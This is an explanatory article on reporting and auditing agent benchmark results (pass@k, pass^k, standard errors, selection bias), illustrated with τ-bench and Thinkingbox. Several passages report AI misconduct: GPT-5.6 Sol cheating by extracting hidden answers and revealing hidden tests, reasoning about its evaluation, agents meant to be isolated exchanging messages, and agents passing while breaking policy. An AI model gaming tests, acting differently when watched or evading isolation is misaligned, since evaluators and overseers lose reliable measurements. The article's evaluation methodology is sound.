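# Reporting and auditing aggregate results from repeated trials of AI agents

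## Tasks, trials and what an agent's score is made of

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act. The model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Researchers and companies measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for success on each, and usually publish the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent may fix a software bug on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next. The published share is therefore an estimate from a sample of attempts, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number.

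### One trial from start to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions.

A *task* is one problem with a fixed starting state and a rule for success. The starting state here is a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a written instruction describing what Mei wants. A second language model reads the instruction and plays Mei. The agent never sees the instruction, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. Mei would like both changes, but if the shop allows only one, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The shop's policy permits a single return or exchange per delivered order, so she has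 to choose.

A *trial* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Here, it begins when the simulated customer makes her request. The *agent* consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. In this task, the scaffold gives the model the shop's policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the database and the simulated customer. A successful agent looks up the order, works out the two savings (54.04 and 41.64), reports them, waits for Mei to confirm, and calls the tool that returns the bottle.

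When the simulated customer ends the conversation, the *grader* scores the trial. In τ-bench, the grader is a short program that compares the final database with the only correct one and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The trial passes if both checks succeed. This pass or fail result is the *outcome*, and the step-by-step log of messages, tool calls and replies is the *trace*.

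Terminology varies between publications. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "outcome" only for the final state of the environment, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database, and uses "transcript" as its main term for the trace. Many papers use "run", which can mean one trial or one pass through the whole benchmark. Readers have to check which, because 10 runs of a 500-task benchmark may be 5,000 trials.

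### Why two trials of one task differ

The most obvious source of variation is deliberate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a routine, the decoder, turns those scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. If token i has score z_i, and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of drawing it is

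p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example of an invented support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so more than a third of trials would start with something other than the lookup. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the lookup's probability to 87%.

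In practice, trials still differ at temperature 0, even though the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. A machine that rounds after each step computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users don't control which other requests are in their batch. The resulting changes in token scores are slight, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, so the decoder picks a different one. In the post's test, 1,000 requests with one prompt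 at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions.

Hardware also affects scores. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues always took the top-scoring token and varied only the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, in 12 combinations. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across these combinations. Higher numerical precision reduced the differences considerably.

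Some environments add variation of their own, and others do not. The database in τ-bench returns the same reply to the same call in the same state. Outside services are less consistent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists delays, rate limits and unstable responses among the causes of inconsistent trials. An agent that searches the live web also finds different pages on different days, so trials run on different days do not really start from the same state.

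The simulated user's messages are also sampled from a language model, so Mei may mention the exchange in her first message in one trial and in her third in another. Yao and colleagues wanted this variation, since a useful agent should cope with different wordings of the same request, but they had to ensure that the wording could not change the correct answer. While writing the retail tasks, they ran each one more than 40 times with a single agent and checked those with low success rates for ambiguous instructions. Even when the instructions are unambiguous, the score measures success only with that simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users.

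Some graders are language models too, and can give the same trace different grades. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports a test in which a judging model graded one fixed set of traces three times. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was 0.95 percentage points for an agent built on GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for one built on Kimi 2.6. Three complete reruns of agents built on the same two models gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. A complete rerun includes a fresh grading, so its scores would be expected to vary at least as much as those from regrading alone, but for Kimi they varied less. The grader's share of the variation does not look negligible, but three repeats are evidently too few to separate it from the agent's, and the two tests may not have used identical settings.

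### How a small difference grows

Any of these differences can start out tiny, but it tends to grow because everything the model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as one loop inside another. Within a message, each token affects the tokens after it, and across the trial, each tool call determines what the agent sees before its next message. A different token may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change which tool runs.

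*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 trials of coding agents and describes one such split in a task from Django, a framework for building websites. Two trials at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the "search" trial, the agent looked inside a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the "check" trial, the agent looked through the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

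They chose this pair as an illustration. Their pairs of trials typically split within the first 1% of the trace, yet many tasks had the same outcome every time, so an early split is not by itself a sign of trouble. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the split but did not prevent it. For one agent, the median position moved from token 5 to token 56. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer trials to vary more, which is plausible, but they did not measure how outcomes vary with length. A longer trial also gives an agent more chances to notice and fix a mistake.

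### Success probability, standard error and interval

Each trial of a task can be treated as a flip of a biased coin, with a fixed probability of passing that nobody can observe directly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this probability measures the task's difficulty for a particular agent and grader, so a different agent may have a quite different probability of passing the same task. The evaluator can observe the share of trials that passed, which is the *estimate* of that probability.

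Suppose the true success probability on one task is 60% and the evaluator runs five trials. Three passes is the likeliest count, but it turns up only 35% of the time. Four passes turn up 26% of the time and two passes 23%. The evaluator could thus easily report 40%, 60% or 80% for the same agent on the same task. The *standard error* puts a size on this scatter: it is the estimated standard deviation that the reported figure would show if someone repeated the whole sampling. For a single task with success probability p and n independent trials it is

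√( p(1 − p) / n )

which for p = 0.6 and n = 5 comes to 0.22, or 22 percentage points. Twenty trials bring it down to 11 points and eighty to 5.5. Halving the error takes four times the work.

A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true probability. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. With 60 passes in 100 trials, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, from roughly 50% to 70%. With 3 passes in 5 trials, a standard exact method for small counts gives a range from about 15% to 95%. Five trials give very little information about one task, although an average over many tasks can still be fairly precise.

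All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If an earlier trial leaves behind a file that affects later ones, or a server failure hits twenty trials at once, that assumption is false and the formula will usually understate the uncertainty.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, had the same problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) observed that papers commonly compared methods on 3 to 10 training runs. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The scores varied so much between samples that published papers may have ranked two of the algorithms in the wrong order. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median score,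 which researchers favoured on these games, requires nearer 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) connects this work directly to the evaluation of coding agents, where Bjarnason and colleagues found that most researchers still run each task only once. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistical literature, also notes that evaluators often treat language models as if they gave the same answer every time.

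### The worked example

The data below are invented. An evaluator gave one agent 40 tasks and ran five trials of each, 200 trials in all.

| Passes out of 5 | Tasks | Trials | Trials that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 200 | 108 |

The evaluator turns the 200 outcomes into one figure by dividing each task's passes by five to get its pass rate, then averaging the 40 rates. The rates add up to 21.6, and 21.6 / 40 = 54%. Dividing all 108 passes by all 200 trials gives the same answer here because every task had the same number of trials.

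A reader can't reconstruct the table from the 54% score. An agent that passed each of the 40 tasks about half the time would score nearly the same, and so would one that always solved 54% of the tasks and never solved the rest. This agent passed 12 tasks every time, failed 10 every time and had mixed results on 18. Someone who wants to use it for refunds needs to know which group the refund tasks fall in.

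The table covers only five trials per task. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task will fail all five trials about a third of the time, so the agent may be able to solve some of the ten tasks it never passed. Others may be impossible as written. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, a broken task is a more common cause than an incapable agent. Five failures are weak evidence for either explanation.

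The percentage also doesn't show whether the evaluator dropped any trials. Suppose ten trials had crashed and the evaluator had run ten more to replace them, making 210 in total. The published figure would still be 54%, but counting the crashes as failures would give 108 successes out of 210, or 51%. Crashes should count as failures if the agent caused them, for example by writing a program that used up all the memory, but not if the cause was something like a power cut in the data centre.

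The figure also doesn't show how the agent passed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in τ-bench can pass after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database exactly as the grader expects. A grader can also wrongly fail a trial. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the expected one, but the grader marked the trial as a failure.

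## Stating what was sampled and what the figure estimates

The evaluator in the worked example has a score of 54% from 200 trials and has to say what the score estimates. It could estimate the agent's performance on these 40 tasks, or on tasks like them, with these 40 treated as a sample. The score is the same either way, but its uncertainty is very different.

### These tasks or tasks like them

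*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is an agent's true average success probability on exactly the tasks tested. *Generalized accuracy* is its true average success probability over a wider population of tasks, of which the evaluator treats the tested ones as a sample.

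Whether to estimate benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A developer who reruns the same 40 tasks after every scaffold change to check whether anything broke needs benchmark accuracy. A company that wants to know how many of next month's software issues the agent will repair needs generalized accuracy, because those issues will be new. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the document, evaluators often want to make the broader claim but may not say which of the two they are estimating.

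The first row below comes from the 200 trials. The other rows are projections from those trials, assuming the evaluator keeps the same 40 tasks and only adds trials.

| Trials per task | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 1.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.0 points |

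With unlimited trials, the evaluator would know the success probability of each of the 40 tasks, and therefore the benchmark accuracy, exactly. But those probabilities range from close to 0 to close to 1, and another set of 40 tasks might include fourteen that the agent almost never solves, where this set has ten. More trials can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive the same split algebraically. One part of the variance comes from chance within tasks and shrinks with more trials, and the other comes from differences between tasks and shrinks only with more tasks.

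Whether a figure estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy can change the conclusion about two systems. NIST points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. The results would then be good evidence that one model did better on this test, but not that it is better at questions of this kind.

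### Whether the tasks are a sample of anything

One objection to generalized accuracy is that benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample of anything, and the evidence supports it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 17.1% used random sampling, where the designers define a space of possible items and draw from it by chance, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Of the 445, 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and a further 27.0% relied on them in part. The review stops at 2024 and covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the shares for current agent benchmarks may differ.

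Bean and colleagues discuss AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A standard error computed from AIME questions does not reflect this problem.

The usual reply is that the population is an assumption, which the evaluator should state. Milletarì and Kundu say their own model assumes that tasks are independent draws from a common population, which the way people build benchmarks does not guarantee. In the worked example, the evaluator might define the population as "issues that the same team would have selected from the same projects by the same procedure". This definition is narrower than "software issues", and readers can dispute it.

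The reply seems right but incomplete. Declaring a population doesn't make the tasks representative of it, and a standard error of 6.4 points is meaningful only if they are roughly representative. An evaluator who can't name a plausible population should report benchmark accuracy without making the broader claim.

### The elements of the sampling design

The sampling design covers where the tasks came from, how the evaluator selected them, how many trials each task received and which trials count. If a team picked 40 issues for their clear descriptions and reliable tests but doesn't say so, readers will assume the score predicts performance on ordinary issues, many of which have neither.

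Evaluators often run only part of a benchmark, and maintainers also change its tasks. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do through a computer's command line, repaired some tasks and removed others that were so easy they no longer distinguished the leading agents. These changes were sensible, but they mean that scores from different versions can't be compared. In the worked example, removing the 12 tasks that the agent always passed would lower its score from 54% to 34%. Removing the 10 that it never passed, perhaps because they look broken, would raise it to 72%. If an evaluator names neither the version nor the subset, readers can't tell which tasks the score covers.

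Readers can use the number of trials per task to judge how much luck affects the score. With one trial of each of the 40 tasks, the standard error of benchmark accuracy would be 5.2 points instead of 2.3.

A model's name alone does not identify the agent that was tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and agent tool, because the tool can change the result. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. They may allow different lengths of input, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The guide also asks evaluators to report reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. When a publication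 leaves these details out, readers attribute to the model effects that came from its agent tool, provider or settings.

Budgets of time, tokens and computing power have a similar effect. In internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later followed the method from that work, running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing limits loose enough not to affect the scores. Loose limits suit a measurement of what agents can do, but a user who will wait only ten minutes for an answer needs the score under a ten-minute limit, which may well be lower.

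Each trial needs a stopping rule, and so does the evaluation as a whole. Take a task with a true success probability of 50%, and an evaluator who runs up to five trials but stops at the first pass. Half the time the first trial passes and the recorded pass rate is 100%. A quarter of the time the pass comes on the second trial, for a rate of 50%, and so on. The average recorded rate is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/16 × 1/4 + 1/32 × 1/5 ≈ 69%

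The estimate is 19 points too high on average, even though all the trials were genuine and the evaluator discarded none. Fixing the number of trials in advance removes the bias.

Some trials end without an ordinary pass or fail because the agent runs out of time, the machine crashes, the model refuses, or the evaluator retries after an error. The evaluator has to specify in the design which of these count, and as what. A time-out is a failure if the time limit is part of the claim. A refusal is normally a failure too, because the user doesn't get the work done, though an evaluator measuring what a model could do without its safeguards may want to exclude it. If the evaluator reruns every failed trial once without disclosing it and keeps the better result, a task with a 50% success probability will appear to have a 75% success probability.

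An evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, shows how much a result can depend on such a rule. It estimated the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those trials as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

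The last element is how much each task and each group of tasks counts. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Equal weights give an average of 50%, but if the first task comes up three times as often as the second, the agent will succeed 35% of the time. Running more trials of some tasks than others can weight them unequally by accident. If the evaluator in the worked example ran five extra trials of each of the 12 easiest tasks, and the agent passed them all, the pooled share would be 168 out of 260, or 65%, while the average of the 40 task rates would still be 54%.

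### What to fix before seeing the results

Most of these choices have several defensible answers. An evaluator who makes them after seeing the scores can pick the answers that favor a preferred result, perhaps without noticing. The standard protection is preregistration, in which evaluators write down their objectives and methods before they collect data. For repeated trials, that means fixing the tasks, the number of trials, the limits, how to treat each way a trial can end, the weights and the summary figure. METR's 11.3-hour estimate is better protected than its other two because marking cheating as failure was already METR's standard method.

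Evaluators have to experiment to find a prompt that the model understands and settings under which the tools work. The International Network recommends doing this on tasks separate from those used for the final score, and calls not doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With a benchmark of 40 tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, so a small benchmark may need a separate source of tuning tasks. The Network's guide covers automated tests of models and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, although the Network says that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents.

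### Choosing the best of several runs

The worked example's 200 trials can be read as five runs of the whole benchmark, with one trial per task in each. If the agent's true benchmark accuracy is 54%, the five runs' scores will still vary, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. Each run is about as likely to score above 54% as below it, so the chance that all five score below is about 1/2⁵, or 3%, and the best run's score will almost always overstate the agent's accuracy.

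The size of the bias follows from a standard result. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the highest of five independent draws lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

54 + 1.16 × 5.2 ≈ 60

An evaluator who publishes the best of five runs will report about 60% on average for an agent whose true figure is 54%. The best of twenty runs would average about 64%. When all the runs are of one agent, publishing their average avoids this overstatement.

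*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing between prompts creates the same bias. Even if several prompts are equally good, one will score highest on a finite set of examples by luck, which inflates its score. Here the evaluator has a reason to keep the winner, since one prompt may really be better, but then has to score it again. Fresh trials of the same tasks are enough for a claim about benchmark accuracy, because they remove the luck of the original trials. A claim about generalized accuracy also needs fresh tasks, because the prompt may happen to suit the tasks used to select it.

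The bias is largest when the selection set is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. When 16 items were used for selection, the final score on those items exceeded accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring both the original and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

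Picking the top score on a leaderboard can overstate the winner's accuracy even when every entrant reports honestly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks on which two agents shared the lead at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from the 500, ranked the entries on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling for the number of tasks, they estimated that the leading score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. Because the method redraws tasks, it corrects the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy, and it assumes that the tasks are random draws.

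### Independence between trials

Two trials of a task are independent if learning the outcome of one would not help someone who already knows the agent's success probability predict the outcome of the other. Averaging over trials reduces error because independent errors partly cancel, but it does not reduce errors that the trials share.

An outage is the simplest case. If a provider's server fails while 20 of the 200 trials are running, and the evaluator counts them as failures, the agent loses about 11 passes and its score drops by more than 5 points, over twice the standard error for benchmark accuracy. Spreading each task's trials over different times prevents a single outage from affecting all five trials of a task, and makes the effect easier to spot.

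Caches can do more harm and are harder to notice. To save money, some programs store a model's replies and reuse them when a request is repeated exactly. If the evaluator leaves this on, five trials of a task may be one trial copied five times, and every task would then have either no passes or five. An evaluator who took the copies for independent trials would think the agent never varies, and would calculate a standard error of zero for benchmark accuracy when the true value is 5.2 points, the same as for a single run.

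State left over from an earlier trial can raise or lower the score. If nobody resets the shop database after the first trial with Mei Davis, the second agent will find that she has already returned her water bottle, and it can't do what she asks. In a coding task, the second agent may find that the first has already made the repair, and pass without doing anything. Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment.

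In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR and Redwood Research published this finding in August, and Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* describes it.

If one language model plays every customer and tends to leave out the order number, all 200 trials share that difficulty. The trials can still be independent measurements of success with that simulator, which the study design should name. Claims about other customers require trials with more than one simulator.

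### Rates of behaviour in constructed scenarios

Researchers also use repeated trials to measure how often an agent lies, cheats or breaks a rule. They usually write a scenario that gives the agent a reason and an opportunity to do so, because waiting for the behaviour in ordinary use would take too long. If an agent lies in 30 of 100 trials of one such scenario, the estimated rate is 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The standard error accounts for chance variation between trials of that scenario, but not for how the rate would vary across other scenarios the researcher could have written.

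The rate of cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol applies to METR's tasks under METR's conditions. It was higher than for any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same scaffold, which is a useful comparison. But METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence such rates. The rate also depends on the opportunities to cheat that the tasks offer. One way the model cheated was to build submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests, and many users' tasks have no hidden tests.

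The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, so the rate in a test could be higher or lower than in a real situation with the same temptation. The International Network warns that cues in the input can have this effect even if the model does not mention being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

Estimating how often the agent lies in actual use requires multiplying its rate of lying in each kind of situation by how often that situation arises, then adding the results. If the invented scenario matched a situation that arises in one conversation out of 10,000, and the agent lied at the same 30% rate there, that situation would contribute 3 lies per 100,000 conversations. The experiment measured the 30% rate but not how often such a situation arises.

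Running the same scenario another thousand times would not show how the agent behaves in other scenarios, just as more trials of the same tasks don't settle generalized accuracy. Each scenario corresponds to a task, so a single scenario is a sample of one. Varying the setting, the wording and the temptation at least shows how much the rate depends on them. The accurate way to report the single-scenario result is "in 30 of 100 trials of this scenario", with the scenario's full text beside it.

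## Choosing the summary: average success, pass@k and pass^k

The 54% in the worked example estimates how often a single attempt at a task succeeds. It suits someone who will run the agent once per task and use the result. Someone who can retry until an attempt works, or who needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time, needs a different summary of the same 200 trials.

### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

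*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent trials of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced its standard estimator. The measure suits tasks where a wrong attempt does little harm and the user can recognise a right one. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests can ask for five programs and keep one that passes. pass@k also suits some security evaluations, since an attacker may need to break in only once.

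Pass@k is a poor fit for the shop in τ-bench. If the agent's first attempt sends Mei Davis the wrong refund, the money is gone before the second attempt starts, and a real shop has no copy of the correct final database to check the attempts against. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k* with τ-bench. It is the probability that all k independent trials of a task succeed, again averaged over tasks.

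For one task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A task that the agent passes 60% of the time has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. Neither figure can be interpreted without k, which should be chosen to match the intended use. Neither figure reflects the resources that the attempts use. Milletarì and Kundu note that retries can be undesirable on long tasks, which take a lot of time and computing power, and suggest also reporting the number of tool calls, retries and tokens.

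### Estimating them from n trials

The evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n trials passed. Take a task with 2 passes in 5 trials. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five trials. Three of these pairs contain only failures, one contains both passes, and six contain one of each. A randomly chosen pair therefore has at least one pass 70% of the time and two passes 10% of the time, and these are the estimates of pass@2 and pass^2 for the task. In general,

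pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator computes the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the evaluation they average out to the true value. Any k trials chosen without looking at their outcomes are independent, so the chance that they all pass is p^k. The pass^k formula averages over every such choice, and an average of unbiased estimates is also unbiased.

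The worked example gives:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 65% | 43% |
| 3 | 70% | 37% |
| 4 | 73% | 33% |
| 5 | 75% | 30% |

Pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the average success rate, so readers can use this to check a published table. With five trials per task, there is only one way to choose five, so pass@5 is the share of tasks with at least one pass (30 of 40) and pass^5 is the share with five passes (12 of 40). The pass^5 estimate for any single task is then either 0 or 1, which is too crude to be useful until it is averaged over tasks. Measuring pass^5 on individual tasks requires many more than five trials of each.

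Some uses require more than one success in k trials, but not all k. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes G-Pass@k, a family of measures in which the evaluator sets the share of the k trials that must pass. Pass@k and pass^k are its two extremes. The worked example scores 55% when at least three of five trials must pass, and 45% when at least four must.

### Two common errors

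pass^5 is not the published average raised to the fifth power, though some evaluators calculate it that way. Here that calculation gives 0.54⁵ = 4.6%, while the estimator gives 30%. The 4.6% is the chance that five tasks, each drawn at random and tried once, all succeed. A manager who wants to know whether a batch of five unrelated tickets will all get done needs something like this figure. pass^5 is the chance that one task drawn at random succeeds five times in a row, which is higher because a task the agent has passed once is probably an easy one. The same shortcut puts pass@5 at 1 − 0.46⁵ = 98% instead of 75%.

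The other, subtler error is to work task by task, as is proper, but estimate each task's pass^k as (c/n)^k, the observed pass rate raised to the power k. In the worked example, this *plug-in* estimate of pass^5 is 36%, six percentage points above the unbiased estimate.

The plug-in estimate is too high on average because the curve p^k is convex, meaning it bends upwards, so an overestimate of p raises the result more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Suppose the true probability is 60% and two evaluators observe pass rates of 40% and 80%. These rates average 60%, but their fifth powers, 1% and 33%, average 17%, while the true pass^5 is 8%. Over all possible results, the plug-in estimate for this task averages 19% with five trials and about 10% with 20. Two teams testing the same agent with different numbers of trials could therefore publish noticeably different plug-in figures, and the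 team that ran fewer trials would tend to publish the higher one.

### Thinkingbox: 507 tasks, 20 trials each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy, all with invented companies and records. As in τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated user, and a trial passes only if the final database matches the expected one. For 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a requirement. Li and colleagues ran 20 trials of every task for each of 18 models. Five of them show how far the summaries can diverge:

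| Model | Average | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) |

The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, has an average success rate of 66.5%, but its score falls to 47.5% when all 20 trials of a task must succeed. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed 231 tasks in every trial and 147 in none, while Kimi-K3 passed 68 in every trial and only 31 in none. Astra looks like a much better choice for processing refunds unattended. If a person checks each attempt and can undo the bad ones, Kimi-K3 would eventually complete more tasks.

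Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimator for pass^20, which they acknowledge is biased. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 passes, so it hardly distinguishes between agents on difficult tasks. The last column of the table gives the unbiased estimate for comparison with the published one. The plug-in estimate is higher by about 5 points for GPT-5.4 and 4 for Kimi-K3 but only 1 for Astra, so it raises scores most for agents with mixed results on many tasks. The published figure for Opus 5 equals 241/507 exactly, which suggests that it came from the unbiased formula. These five models rank in the same order under both estimators.

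pass^20 is also very sensitive to faults outside the agent. Li and colleagues count connection and other system errors as failures. If such errors hit 1% of trials at random, an otherwise perfect agent would have an average of 99% but a pass^20 of only 82%. The simulated user is another possible source. In an audit of 19,390 of its follow-up messages, two judging models flagged 6.3% as making unsupported claims that mattered to the task or contradicting the evidence, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. One misleading message in 20 conversations is enough to lose a task.

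Milletarì and Kundu used the benchmark to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training with reinforcement learning. The training raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. At k = 5 and k = 20, the estimates of pass^k also rose, but the 95% intervals for the difference in pass@k included zero. An evaluator who looked only at pass@20 would have seen almost no effect. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

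### When k is larger than the number of trials

With five trials per task, the formula can't give pass@10 because it requires at least ten trials. A better formula wouldn't help, since five trials don't provide enough information to determine pass@10.

With one trial per task, an agent that has a 54% chance of passing each task scores about the same as one that always passes 54% of the tasks and always fails the rest, however many tasks the evaluator adds. But pass@2 is 79% for the first agent and 54% for the second. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general result for tasks treated as draws from a population. The distribution of pass counts in n trials per task determines pass@k for every k up to n. For larger k, it generally leaves a range of possible values, however many tasks there are, with exceptions such as an agent that always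 passes every task.

In the worked example, 25% of tasks had no pass in five trials. If that share were exactly right for the population, the share with no pass in ten trials would be between 0.25² (about 6%) and 25%, so pass@10 would be between 75% and 94%. It would be 75% if the agent could never solve any of those tasks. The pass counts for the other tasks narrow this range, but the 25% is itself uncertain because it comes from a small number of tasks, which widens the range.

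Singh and Singh examined how wide the range gets in practice, using published results in which language models answered each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times. They asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could have concluded about pass@1000. In four sets of results, the highest failure rate compatible with the 16 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. The range is wide because of problems with a very low but non-zero success probability. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it will fail all 16 attempts 92% of the time, which looks the same as a problem it can never solve, yet it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

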